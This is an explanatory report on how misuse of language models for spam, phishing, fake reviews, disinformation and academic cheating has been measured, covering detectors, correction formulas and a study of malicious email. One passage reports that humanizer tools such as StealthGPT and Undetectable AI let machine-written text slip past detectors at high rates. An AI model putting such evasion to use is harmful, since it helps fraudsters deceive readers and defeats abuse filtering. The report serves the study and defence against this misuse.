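# Misuse of language models for phishing, fake reviews, disinformation, cheating and spam: what has been measured and what is anecdotal

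## What misuse was expected of language models, and what counts as measuring it?

A language model is a computer program that writes text on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known products that run on one. The program learns statistical patterns from a very large body of existing text. It then writes by assigning a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next, picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. The resulting text reads fluently and costs very little to produce. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020), which introduced GPT-3, put the energy cost of generating a hundred pages at a few cents.

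That price worried people because much dishonest writing had been expensive to produce. A fraudster who wanted to send a thousand strangers different letters in flawless French had to hire people who could write them, as did a seller who wanted five hundred enthusiastic reviews.

Five abuses depend mainly on text, and all are older than language models. Phishing messages impersonate someone trusted, such as a bank, to obtain passwords, money or access. Spear phishing tailors the message to one recipient with facts about that person, and business email compromise is email fraud that impersonates an executive, colleague or supplier to obtain a payment or information. A fake review does not report a real customer's experience, whether a person or a model wrote it. Disinformation is false or misleading material that someone spreads to deceive. It is often part of a covert influence operation,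 an organised attempt to sway opinion that hides who is behind it. Academic dishonesty here means handing in a model's work as one's own against the rules. Spam is unwanted bulk messages sent by email or through comments, forms and forums, and it includes both advertising and abuse.

Text is machine-written if a language model wrote or substantially rewrote it, but this does not necessarily make it dishonest. For example, an honest review that a customer translates with a language model is machine-written but not fake.

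### What people predicted, and what OpenAI met

OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, announced a model called GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). It named four malicious uses it feared: misleading news articles, online impersonation, automated abusive or fake social media posts, and automated spam and phishing. It therefore withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and released a much smaller one. In May 2019 it adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions to give outsiders time to study each, while sharing the largest ones with selected partners. It released the full model that November. OpenAI described the policy as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

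The evidence behind these fears consisted of text samples generated by the model. OpenAI's staff had trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews, and it could then write reviews for a given star rating and product category. On familiar topics, the model produced reasonable text about half the time. This evidence showed what the model could do, but nobody had yet caught a fraudster using it.

A year later Brown and colleagues, also at OpenAI, published a longer list that included misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent academic essays, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and pretexting, which means inventing a story to persuade someone to hand something over. They reasoned that many of these activities are limited by the supply of people who write well enough, and that a good model would remove that limit.

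The researchers also monitored forums and chat groups where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud. They saw a lot of discussion of misusing GPT-2 after its release in 2019, which correlated with press coverage of the technology. Since then they had found fewer experiments and "no successful deployments". State-backed groups do not plan in public, so for those the researchers consulted professional threat analysts, who had noticed no discernible change in operations. One explanation they offered was that the models were unreliable. Even if a propaganda bot writes coherent text 99% of the time, a person still has to catch the other 1%. Such monitoring misses anyone who works privately, so it is better evidence that misuse was rare among people who discuss fraud in these groups than that it was absent.

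It remained unclear which abuse would matter most. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a workshop report on GPT-3, discussed whether to worry more about low-grade spam for profit or persuasive disinformation from states.

The most systematic forecast came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022) described 21 risks and sorted them into "observed" and "anticipated". It classed disinformation as observed, citing an experiment in which readers could not tell a model's fake news from fake news by human writers, and a college student who made headlines by showing that GPT-3 could write compelling fake news. "Observed" therefore meant that someone had seen the capability in a model, not that propagandists were using one. The paper classed fraud, scams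 and cheating in exams as anticipated. The work was done between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, according to a longer first version, *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021).

In June 2020 OpenAI began offering GPT-3 through an API, which let outside developers send text to the model and receive its responses. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company reported that it had stopped "hundreds of actors" trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation. It gave two examples that had figured less prominently in its early risk assessments than influence operations: "spam promotions for dubious medical products and roleplaying of racist fantasies".

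OpenAI gave these as examples. It did not say that medical spam was the most common abuse or break down the hundreds by type. Both of its earlier lists had included spam, so the company had foreseen this abuse but underrated it. It had also guessed wrong about the form disinformation would take. OpenAI capped the length of the model's output because earlier propagandists had written long misleading articles by hand. A pilot study then found that the cap had little effect on rule-breaking, and OpenAI came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater risk.

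This account was clearly better evidence of what people did with a language model than the forecasts were. But it covers only one company's customers, and only those caught by a system that the company first built to look for political deception and malware.

### Five kinds of evidence

OpenAI's "hundreds" is a count, while the fake-news experiment that Weidinger and colleagues relied on is a demonstration. Writers on misuse often present such findings together as if they were answers to the same question. A hypothetical online shop that sells kettles and has 50,000 customer reviews shows how much they differ.

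| Kind of evidence | In the kettle shop | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | A researcher has a model write 50 reviews, and test shoppers cannot tell them from 50 real ones | A model can write a convincing review | Whether anyone does this |
| Documented case | One seller admits to posting a fake review that a model wrote | It has happened | Whether it is common |
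| Count | In a year the moderators remove 400 fake reviews that they attribute to language models | Fakes of this kind number in the hundreds, if the moderators judge correctly | How many they missed, and out of what total |
| Prevalence | Staff draw 1,000 of the 50,000 reviews at random and find 80 machine-written | About 8% of the shop's reviews are machine-written | How many of those are fake, and what effect they have |
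| Measured harm | The shop hides known fakes from a random half of its visitors, who return 4% of the kettles they buy; visitors who still see the fakes return 6% | The fakes lead people to buy kettles they regret | Whether fakes by human writers would have done the same |

A documented case of misuse needs evidence both that the text was dishonest and that a model wrote it. A review that still contains a chatbot's stock phrase shows only that a model was involved. A confession from the seller would show that the review was also dishonest.

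Counts of misuse depend on how much effort goes into finding it. If the shop hires twice as many moderators, removals may double even in a year when the number of fakes falls. A count also means little without a denominator, the total it is drawn from, since 400 fakes are 0.8% of 50,000 reviews but 40% of 1,000.

Prevalence already includes a denominator, provided that the sample is random. If staff identify 80 of 1,000 sampled reviews as machine-written, the margin of sampling error is about 1.7 percentage points either way, so the true share is probably between 6.3% and 9.7%. That range assumes that staff can recognise machine-written text without error, which neither people nor detection software can do. Across the whole shop, 8% is 4,000 reviews. These include all the reviews that honest customers had a model translate or tidy, so comparing the 4,000 with the 400 removals doesn't show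 that moderators miss nine fakes in ten.

Harm is the hardest thing to measure because it requires a comparison with people who were not exposed to the abuse. The shop's experiment is invented and cleaner than almost any real evidence, but it still measures the harm of fake reviews rather than the harm of language models. Sellers bought fake reviews from human writers long before 2019. To find what the models added, the shop would need to know how many fake reviews it would have had without them, and whether those would have misled fewer buyers.

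### What collections of incidents show

Much of the public evidence on misuse consists of cases that researchers or volunteers gather from the press. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, covers 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024, which the researchers found with a tool that scans social media, blogs and news sites and with their own keyword search. The most common aim was manipulating opinion (27%), followed by making money (21%), for instance with mass-produced low-quality books and articles, and scams and fraud (18%). Most cases required little technical skill.

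The percentages by aim are shares of 249 recorded uses of a tactic, not of the 191 cases, because one case could involve several tactics. Of those 249 uses, 37 had research as their aim, so the collection mixes demonstrations with abuse. Its examples include a report that researchers had used GPT-3 to send mass emails to state legislators, and another that a criminal chatbot called WormGPT "can be used" to write effective phishing emails. Marchal and colleagues also recorded which medium each tactic used. Text accounted for 78 of 258 entries, and images, audio and video for the rest. Impersonation, the most frequent tactic, involved text in 3 of 56 entries.

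Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a larger, later study, *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, which classed 198 of 499 incidents from two public databases as malicious use. Text generators were behind 219 of the 499, more than any other medium, but a frequent problem in those incidents was false statements by the model itself. Malicious use was the leading cause of incidents involving images, audio and video, and much of it involved deepfakes, which are faked likenesses of real people. When a report did not make clear whether anyone had been harmed, Li and colleagues coded the worst case they could imagine, so their harm categories do not measure actual harm.

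*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 entries added between May and July 2026 to the AI Incident Database, one of their two sources. They include 27 on scams and impersonation and 25 on political influence. Fourteen of the political entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because Atherton, the database's editor, noticed reports of faked media around an election there and then worked backwards through the local press. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs in a place. Some of the 148 entries also record events from years before, so the total is not a count of incidents in those three months.

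Trends over time have the same weakness. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, noted that reports in the AI Incident Database rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in news from around the world. By September 2026 it listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards. OECD staff observe that incidents are getting more coverage but have fallen as a share of all news about AI. That share is a better measure than the raw amount of coverage, but it still measures what the press reports. The OECD acknowledges on its *AI Incidents* page that incidents in the media are probably a small subset of the total.

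Suppose that people send *N* emails in a year, that a share *p* of them are machine-written phishing, and that a fraction *r* of those reach a newspaper and then a database. The database will hold *N* × *p* × *r* cases, so nobody can work out the prevalence, *p*, from the number of cases without knowing *r*. If the number of cases doubles, people may be sending more email, criminals may be using models more, or editors may have become more interested.

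The share of cases that gets reported also varies widely between types of misuse, so the number of database entries cannot show which type is more common. Marchal and colleagues include the case of a finance worker who paid out $25 million after a video call with faked coworkers, which newspapers were bound to report. Students who hand in machine-written essays try to avoid notice, so Li and colleagues expect academic cheating to be scarce in incident databases even if it is common.

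## How can anyone tell how much text is machine-written?

The kettle shop's figure of 8% depended on staff recognising machine-written reviews without error, but real readers do much worse. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, asked five admissions officers at an American master's programme to rate how likely each essay was to come from a language model. Using their ratings to tell which of two essays was machine-written, when the other was human, would succeed about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (2025) found that heavy users of ChatGPT are more accurate, but hiring enough of them to read a million emails is impractical. Most estimates therefore come from detectors, programs that estimate whether a text is machine-written, or from statistics on word use.

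### How detectors work

Some detectors score how predictable a text is. They run a language model over the text and record the probability the model gives to each word, based on the words before it. Language models mostly pick words with a high probability, so machine-written text tends to have high probabilities throughout, while people more often choose less probable words. The detector averages the results into a score called perplexity, which is 10 if every word has a probability of one in ten. A lower perplexity means the text is more predictable, and the detector is more likely to flag it.

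The weakness of this method is that some human prose is predictable too. Newer versions compare the score with a baseline. Binoculars, a free detector, uses two language models and compares the text's perplexity with how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. Fast-DetectGPT also scores many altered versions of the text, on the theory that a machine-written original will be more probable than the altered versions.

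The other main approach is to train a classifier. Developers collect texts that people wrote, have language models write counterparts of the same kind and length, and train a neural network to tell the two sets apart. The texts are matched because a network trained only on human essays and machine-written adverts might learn to tell essays from adverts. Pangram is a commercial classifier whose developers also look for human texts that it wrongly flags and retrain it on those, a step called hard-negative mining. Originality.ai is also a classifier. Accounts differ on whether GPTZero, another commercial product, uses perplexity or a classifier.

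Every detection method produces a score, but unlike a plagiarism checker, a detector cannot show a source that would confirm it. Someone has to choose the score above which a text counts as machine-written. Raising this threshold lowers the false-positive rate (the share of human texts that the detector wrongly flags), but it also lowers the sensitivity (the share of machine-written texts that it catches), as Jabarian and Imas (2025) describe in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*.

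### How often detectors are wrong

Detectors of machine-written text got a bad reputation in 2023. OpenAI launched one that January and withdrew it within six months. It caught 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text, according to the review *Reimagining pharmacology education*. At Stanford University, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers (*GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, 2023). On average the detectors flagged 61% of the essays, according to Liang's thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). They made almost no mistakes on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. The TOEFL essays that all seven flagged had especially low perplexity, meaning that a language model could easily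 predict their wording, which suggests that the detectors were penalising a limited vocabulary. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the wording, the detectors flagged fewer of the essays.

The best commercial detectors are now far better. Jabarian and Imas tested three of them on 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and on machine-written counterparts, covering six genres from novels to restaurant reviews. The research group Epoch AI tested the versions available in June 2026 on 495 human-written passages of about 500 words each and on text from three recent models.

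| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas: human text wrongly flagged, by genre | 0–0.8% | 0–2.4% | 0–2.2% |
| Jabarian and Imas: machine text missed, by genre and model | 0–2% | 0–7% | 0–4.5% |
| Epoch AI: human text wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |
| Epoch AI: machine text from a simple request, missed | 0% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Epoch AI: machine text imitating a given author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |

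The 2025 figures somewhat overstate the detectors' accuracy because Jabarian and Imas tuned each detector's threshold on the same texts they tested it on. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, Originality.ai missed up to 37% of the text from one model. Flagging 0 out of 495 human texts also doesn't prove that a detector never wrongly flags them, since one with a true error rate of 0.6% would get that result about one time in twenty.

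Short texts are harder to classify, which matters for reviews and comments. On Amazon reviews of under 50 words, GPTZero missed between 1% and 13% of the machine-written ones, depending on the model that wrote them, and Pangram missed at most 1.5%. Both wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the human-written ones. Originality.ai rejected some passages as too short to score.

Deliberate evasion is a bigger problem. Programs called humanizers rewrite machine-written text to get it past detectors. After Jabarian and Imas ran their passages through one called StealthGPT, GPTZero missed about half or more in most genres, while Pangram still caught nearly all the longer ones. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used a different humanizer, Undetectable AI, on abstracts of research papers, and both Pangram and GPTZero then missed more than 96%. Karr and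 colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made scientific sense. Even so, the results show that a detector can resist one humanizer and fail against another. Detection rates measured on text that nobody has tried to disguise will therefore be too high for fraudsters who do disguise theirs.

The disadvantage for non-native writers has shrunk in at least some products. Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants, or those who had taken an English test, more often than others. Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, reported a significant gap only in texts under 300 words, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). The same paper raises the concern that detectors also misjudge autistic writers, but the evidence for this is so far anecdotal.

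An estimate of how much text is machine-written is of very little use unless the detector is named, because free detectors still differ enormously. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 of them on more than 100,000 documents that non-native speakers had sent to an editing service between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars wrongly flagged almost none of the documents, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and a method based on word ranks flagged all of them. Some of that spread comes from the test itself, which converted all the scores to one scale and applied the same threshold to each. But professional human editing also changed the results in opposite directions. After editing, the share flagged by Fast-DetectGPT rose from 25% to 32%, while the share flagged by a detector called MAGE fell from 17% to 8%.

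### From flagged texts to a share

A detector that is too unreliable to justify accusing one student can still give a good estimate of the share of machine-written text across a whole university. The accuracy of that estimate depends on how many errors the detector makes in total, and simple arithmetic can correct for them if the error rates are known.

Let *p* be the true share of machine-written texts, *s* the sensitivity and *f* the false-positive rate. The detector flags a fraction *s* of the machine-written texts and a fraction *f* of the human ones, so

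flagged share = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

An error of two percentage points in a detector's false-positive rate matters much more when the detector flags few texts than when it flags many. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written emails and flags 3% of a company's incoming email. If its false-positive rate is 1%, the true share of machine-written emails is (3 − 1) / (80 − 1), or about 2.5%. If the rate is 3%, the true share is zero, because the detector would have flagged that many emails even if people had written them all. If the detector instead flags 51% of the emails, the true share is about 63% with a false-positive rate of 1% and about 62% with a rate of 3%.

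The first case also shows why the share of machine-written text is easier to estimate than the origin of a single text. Among 10,000 emails with a true share of 2.5%, the detector flags 200 of the 250 machine-written emails and about 98 of the 9,750 human-written ones. About a third of the flagged emails are therefore human-written, but correcting the total for the detector's error rates still gives a share of 2.5%.

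High figures are more vulnerable to errors in the detector's sensitivity. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a flagged share of 51% means a true share of 85% if the sensitivity is 60% instead of 80%. The true share would be 50.5% even if the detector caught everything, so at that false-positive rate at least half of the emails are machine-written.

If the false-positive rate exceeds the flagged share, the formula gives a negative number. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to a different kind of classifier, sets such results to zero. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which searches police crash reports for injuries to pregnant women, warns that at a prevalence near one in a thousand, almost any false-positive rate produces more false cases than true ones, and the corrected count "becomes meaningless". Abuses such as machine-written spear phishing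 could easily be that rare.

The correction needs a false-positive rate for the same kind of text, which researchers can estimate from text written before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hardly anyone was using language models to write before then, so nearly every flag on such text is a false positive. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on applications from three admissions cycles up to 2022, the last of which closed the day after ChatGPT's release, and it flagged virtually none. In *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, Elazar and Antoniak (2026) ran Pangram on computer-science papers from 2020 to 2022, and it flagged none. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports no false positives for Pangram or GPTZero on 200 older texts from news sites, Wikipedia, Reddit and research abstracts. With a sample of 200, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, which would account for half the flags if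 a detector flagged 3% of texts.

Calibrating a detector on old text assumes that people still write as they did in 2022. If they have picked up phrases from chatbots, the false-positive rate will have risen unnoticed. Old text also can't be used to measure sensitivity. For that, researchers have to generate machine-written text themselves and hope that it resembles what people really produce, which it may not. In laboratory tests, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero almost always agree on text that comes straight from a model. But in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero labelled as human 108 of 500 articles that Pangram had labelled machine-written. Nobody knows which detector was right, and real articles may mix human and machine writing.

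### Estimating a share from word counts

Researchers can estimate the machine-written share of a large collection without judging individual texts. For example, an adjective might occur in 1 of every 1,000 sentences written by people and 21 of every 1,000 written by a language model. It would be nearly useless as evidence about one sentence. But if it occurs in 3 of every 1,000 sentences in a large collection, the correction formula gives a machine-written share of (3 − 1) / (21 − 1), or 10%. The word acts as a very weak detector, with a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 2.1%, but the size of the collection makes up for this.

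Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, built an estimator that does this with all adjectives at once. They studied peer reviews, the reports in which scientists assess one another's papers. They gathered reviews from before ChatGPT and had a language model review the same papers under the same instructions. They used the two sets to calculate how often each adjective occurs in a human-written sentence and in a machine-written one. Then they looked for the mix of human and machine-written sentences that made the adjectives in the new reviews most probable.

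The researchers tested the method on mixtures of human and machine-written reviews, with the machine-written share ranging from 0% to 25%. Its estimates of that share were off by at most 2.4 percentage points, even for conferences that had supplied none of the training data. The best classifier they compared, which judged each text separately, was off by up to 11.2 points on those conferences. Light proofreading by ChatGPT barely changed the estimate, but the method counted text that ChatGPT had expanded from a reviewer's notes as machine-written.

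The method is less accurate on text that differs from its reference texts. When Elazar and Antoniak applied it to computer-science papers from before ChatGPT, it put the machine-written share at 13.1% for survey articles and 1.9% for other papers, though the true share was close to zero in both groups. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, built a version of the estimator on journal abstracts from around the world and ran it on papers from 2021. Its estimates averaged 4.4%, but were 17% in economics and management, under 1% in mathematics, about 9% for the United States and 1% or less for Russia. They found that such errors arise because polished English prose in some fields already resembled a chatbot's, so the method is biased against the writers whom the detectors of 2023 favoured. Using separate reference texts for every country and field removed most of the differences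 between groups, but the average stayed at 4% to 5%.

Results also depend on which model and instructions produced the machine-written reference texts. Two teams using such methods on the same set of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 estimated the share at 35% and 18%, according to *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026).

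Excess-word counts avoid that choice because they need no machine-written reference texts. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths in the Covid pandemic. They examined more than 15 million biomedical abstracts from 2010 to 2024, projected how often each word should have appeared in 2024 and measured the surplus. They set out the reasoning in an earlier version, *Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (2024). "Delves" was 28 times as frequent as expected, but it is rare. "Potential" appeared in 4.5 percentage points more abstracts than expected, so a model must have processed at least 4.5% of them. Groups of words give a higher minimum, which was 13.5% for 2024 in the published study.

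The result is a lower bound because a model can rewrite an abstract without using any of the listed words. Holzwarth and colleagues show that it may be far below the true share. In December 2025, 50% of the abstracts in their biomedical collection contained the word "these", where the earlier trend predicted 33%. The plain surplus is 17 percentage points, but it leaves out machine-written abstracts that would have contained "these" anyway. The share of machine-written abstracts that contain the word is unknown, so they assumed 100%, which gives the smallest machine-written share consistent with the data: (50 − 33) / (100 − 33), or 25%. They then combined words until almost every machine-written text should contain at least one, which brings the minimum close to the true share. In simulations, the estimate was within two percentage points of the true share. For 2024, they estimated that 31%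 of abstracts were machine-written, compared with 12% to 16% in studies that used the plain surplus.

These estimates depend on projecting how people would have written without language models, and that projection becomes less reliable every year. Some people may be picking up chatbot vocabulary while others avoid words like "delve" that now look suspicious, and Holzwarth and colleagues cannot tell which effect is stronger. Kobak and colleagues note that native speakers may be better at deleting a model's odd word choices, which would make their use of models look rarer than it is.

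The crudest method is to search for chatbot phrases, such as "as an AI language model", that users forgot to delete. False positives are rare and easy to remove, since most come from texts that discuss chatbots. But the search catches only a tiny and unknown fraction of machine-written text. If it finds 50 reviews, and one machine-written review in 1,000 contains the phrase, there are 50,000 machine-written reviews. If one in 10,000 does, there are 500,000. The count is also unreliable for measuring trends, because it can fall when users become more careful or a new model stops producing the phrase.

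### What a flag cannot show

When a detector flags a text that a model has substantially rewritten, it is right about the wording but may badly mislead readers about what the writer did. Karr and colleagues took abstracts from 2013 to 2015 and asked a Google model to improve the prose. Pangram then flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%, although neither had flagged any of the originals. When the model instead wrote a new abstract from the article, Pangram flagged 97% and GPTZero 84%. In a table of results, most of the improved abstracts that Pangram flagged would therefore look the same as abstracts a model had written from scratch. The request went beyond correcting grammar, so these figures are weak evidence of what happens when someone only fixes commas.

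*ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) discusses a study with a similar result. In that study, 97% to 100% of original letters to medical journals passed as human, but a detector flagged 75% to 85% after ChatGPT polished them. The score can also depend on which assistant edited the text. In *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools*, GPTZero gave human abstracts an average probability of being machine-written of 20% after ChatGPT improved them and 56% after Gemini did.

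Intent is even harder to establish from the text. The applicants whom Isley and colleagues studied had signed a statement that they had not used such tools, so a correct flag meant that an applicant had broken a rule. A correctly flagged product review may still be honest, because the customer may have used a model to translate it. To show that the review is fake, an investigator needs evidence from outside the text, such as a purchase record or a payment from the seller. Showing harm requires evidence about readers, which analysis of the wording cannot provide.

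### Bans, removals, surveys and complaints

Several other kinds of figures do not depend on detectors. Companies that run language models can see what their customers ask for, which gives them evidence of intent that detectors cannot provide. The number of accounts they report banning for fraud or propaganda usually understates misuse. Like OpenAI's early count, it leaves out other companies' customers and anyone who was not caught. It also leaves out fraudsters who run freely downloadable models on their own computers, because they have no account to ban. The number can also overstate how many people are involved, because one person may open many accounts.

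Platforms such as online shops and social networks publish how many reviews, posts or accounts they have removed. They generally remove material because it is fake or breaks some other rule, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The totals include human-written material and leave out machine-written abuse that moderators missed, so they can overstate or understate the amount of machine-written abuse.

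Surveys can reach people whose use of a model software cannot detect, and researchers can ask them what they used it for. The main weakness of surveys is that people under-report conduct that might get them into trouble. Holzwarth and colleagues suspect that even scientists do this. In one publisher's survey in mid-2025, over 70% of scientists said they used language models for help with writing. Surveys can also overcount if enthusiasts are more likely to answer, or if researchers ask about "using AI" and count students who only asked a chatbot to explain a theorem as cheats.

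Complaints to the police or consumer agencies come closest to measuring harm, because victims report what they lost. But many victims never complain, so the totals are too low, and those who do complain rarely know whether a person or a model wrote the message that fooled them. A rise in complaints can therefore show that fraud is growing, but not that language models are the cause.

Most of these figures come from organisations with a stake in the results. Firms that sell detectors or email security benefit when machine-written abuse looks common, and detector firms also benefit when their error rates look low. According to *Reimagining pharmacology education*, Turnitin advertised a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 and later conceded that it could be up to four times higher in some cases. Companies that make language models want misuse to look rare and themselves to look vigilant, and reporting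 many bans that affect only a small share of users helps with both. Review sites want to report many removals and few remaining fakes.

A conflict of interest is a reason to look for independent confirmation, which sometimes exists. Pangram's developers ranked their own product first in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024). Jabarian and Imas, who declare no conflict of interest, also ranked it first. Karr and colleagues, who thank Pangram for access to its software, still concluded that no university should punish a student on a detector's score alone.

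## How much spam and fraudulent email do language models write?

By April 2025, language models were writing at least 51% of the spam and at least 14% of the business email compromise detected by Barracuda Networks, an email security company, according to *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). Researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and Barracuda carried out the study, which was the first large one on the question. Asaf Cidon, a Columbia professor and co-author, describes almost all earlier research as "extremely anecdotal and speculative" in Shein's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (2025).

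### The Barracuda study

The researchers ran three detection methods on a collection of hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025. They calibrated each method on emails from before ChatGPT's release and on a varied set that they generated with language models.

All three methods showed a steady rise after ChatGPT's release, especially in spam. Their agreement is good evidence for the trend, since a fault in only one method would be unlikely to produce the same rise in the other two. It is weaker evidence for the exact share of machine-written email. The figures of 51% and 14% come only from the most precise method, the one whose flags were most often correct. A detector usually gains precision by not flagging doubtful emails, and every machine-written email it misses is counted as human. Hao and colleagues therefore present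 their estimates as minimums.

Suppose a detector flags 14% of fraud emails as written by a language model and has a false-positive rate of 1%. After correcting for detector errors, the true share is about 16% if the detector catches 80% of model-written emails (its sensitivity), and 22% if it catches 60%. With a false-positive rate of 5% and a sensitivity of 80%, the true share is 12%. These error rates are hypothetical. False positives distort low shares the most, so "more than half of spam" is a safer claim than "one fraud email in seven".

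*AI Now Generates Majority of Spam and Malicious Emails* (Coker) reports that the machine-written share of spam rose steadily from November 2022 until early 2024, jumped in March 2024, and then fluctuated before peaking at 51% in April 2025. This widely quoted figure is the highest point of an unsteady series and comes from its last month. The machine-written share of business email compromise rose less. *Over Half of All Spam Emails Are Now AI-generated* (Greenberg) describes a spike in July 2023 that took it just above a tenth, and by April 2025 it had reached only 14%. Cidon expects it to keep growing, but people were still writing the great majority of these fraudulent emails in April 2025.

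Nobody knows what caused the jump in March 2024. Cidon suggested to Coker that attackers might have started using newly released models, or that the kinds of spam they send might have changed. The second possibility makes the whole series harder to interpret. In a hypothetical example, language models write 80% of adverts for cheap loans and 10% of lottery scams, and there is no other spam. If loan adverts grow from a quarter of all spam to half, the machine-written share rises from 27.5% to 45%, although no spammer has changed how they write.

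### What the senders use models for

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) also compared the emails it classed as machine-written with the rest. The machine-written ones were more formal and linguistically sophisticated and had fewer grammatical errors, but they did not convey significantly more urgency, which is the classic way to make someone pay before thinking. The senders seem to have kept their old tactics and improved their English. This would help fraudsters who aren't native speakers, since most recipients lived in countries where English is widely spoken.

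The finding about polish may be partly circular. Many detectors respond to smooth, predictable prose, so the emails they flag will tend to be smoother than the ones they pass. The urgency result is harder to explain this way, and it is more informative because it suggests that models had not made the typical message more manipulative.

The collection also contained reworded versions of the same message, such as two spam emails shown in Barracuda's post that make the same pitch with some phrases changed. Filters that match known text will have trouble catching such copies, and a language model can produce any number of them for almost nothing. Barracuda writes that attackers "appear to be" testing which wordings get past filters and draw more clicks, much as marketers use A/B testing to find the better of two versions of an advert.

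The suggestion of A/B testing is a guess about the senders' motives. To run such a test, a spammer has to record how each version performed and use the results to change the next mailing, and the existence of several versions does not show that anyone did this. A wish to evade filters would explain the versions just as well. *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds* (Wang, 2025), the university's own announcement, omits this caution and lists A/B testing among the key findings as something attackers do.

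Rewording also affects what the 51% means, because it is a share of emails. A spammer who has a model write 100,000 versions of an advert adds as much to it as 100,000 people who each have it write one. A few heavy users could therefore produce half of all spam even if most spammers never used a language model.

### One company's intercepted email

The study included only emails that Barracuda had detected. The company thinks machine-written emails probably get past its filters more often than human-written ones. If so, they are underrepresented in the study. The effect is probably modest for spam, because the filters catch nearly all of it. It could be large for business email compromise, where a message may be a few polite lines with no suspicious link or attachment.

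If Barracuda catches 80% of human-written frauds but only 40% of machine-written ones, a machine-written share of 14% among the frauds it catches would mean a share of about 25% among all the frauds sent to its customers. If the filter were instead twice as good at catching machine-written frauds, perhaps because they resemble each other, the true share would be about 8%. Without an estimate of what the filter misses, "conservative" can describe only the share among detected emails.

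The customers of one company are also not a representative sample of the world's inboxes. In its post, Barracuda nonetheless concludes that a language model probably wrote most of the emails in the average junk folder, and others went further. Okeke (2025) applied the result to global spam in the headline *AI Now Powers Over Half of Global Spam Emails, Research Finds*. So did the OECD's *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails* (2025), an entry in its incident monitor with a summary labelled as AI-generated. The headline of TechRadar's *Major spam email warning* attributes "almost all of your junk mail" to AI, though the article gives the correct figure of 51%.

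Coker's and Greenberg's articles make a less obvious error by applying the 51% to "malicious and spam emails" together. The 51% is the study's estimate for spam alone, which includes a lot of unwanted advertising. The study's estimate for a serious kind of fraud is just over a quarter as high, and neither figure is an estimate for phishing as a whole. A reader of these articles could wrongly conclude that AI writes half of all malicious email.

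Barracuda has a commercial interest in the subject, and its post ends by recommending security software that uses AI. But a company trying to frighten customers would not have invented these results. According to the post's title, the use of AI in advanced attacks is at an earlier stage, and Cidon told Shein that machine-written spam was nothing to worry about as long as it remained text. He was concerned about cheap voice cloning, which could make impersonation of executives more effective. The best check on the study would be to repeat the measurement on another company's email.

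The study also has no figure for legitimate email, so it cannot show whether spammers use language models more than other people do. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024), a post from the year before, proposes that detecting machine-written email could help filters recognise spam, and mentions a research group working on such a detector. How much this would help depends on how much legitimate email is also machine-written. If models write 51% of spam and 5% of legitimate email, machine-written messages are about ten times as common in spam, and detecting them is useful. If models write 40% of legitimate email, the ratio is about 1.3 and detection is nearly useless. The second case becomes more likely as more office workers draft their emails with a chatbot.

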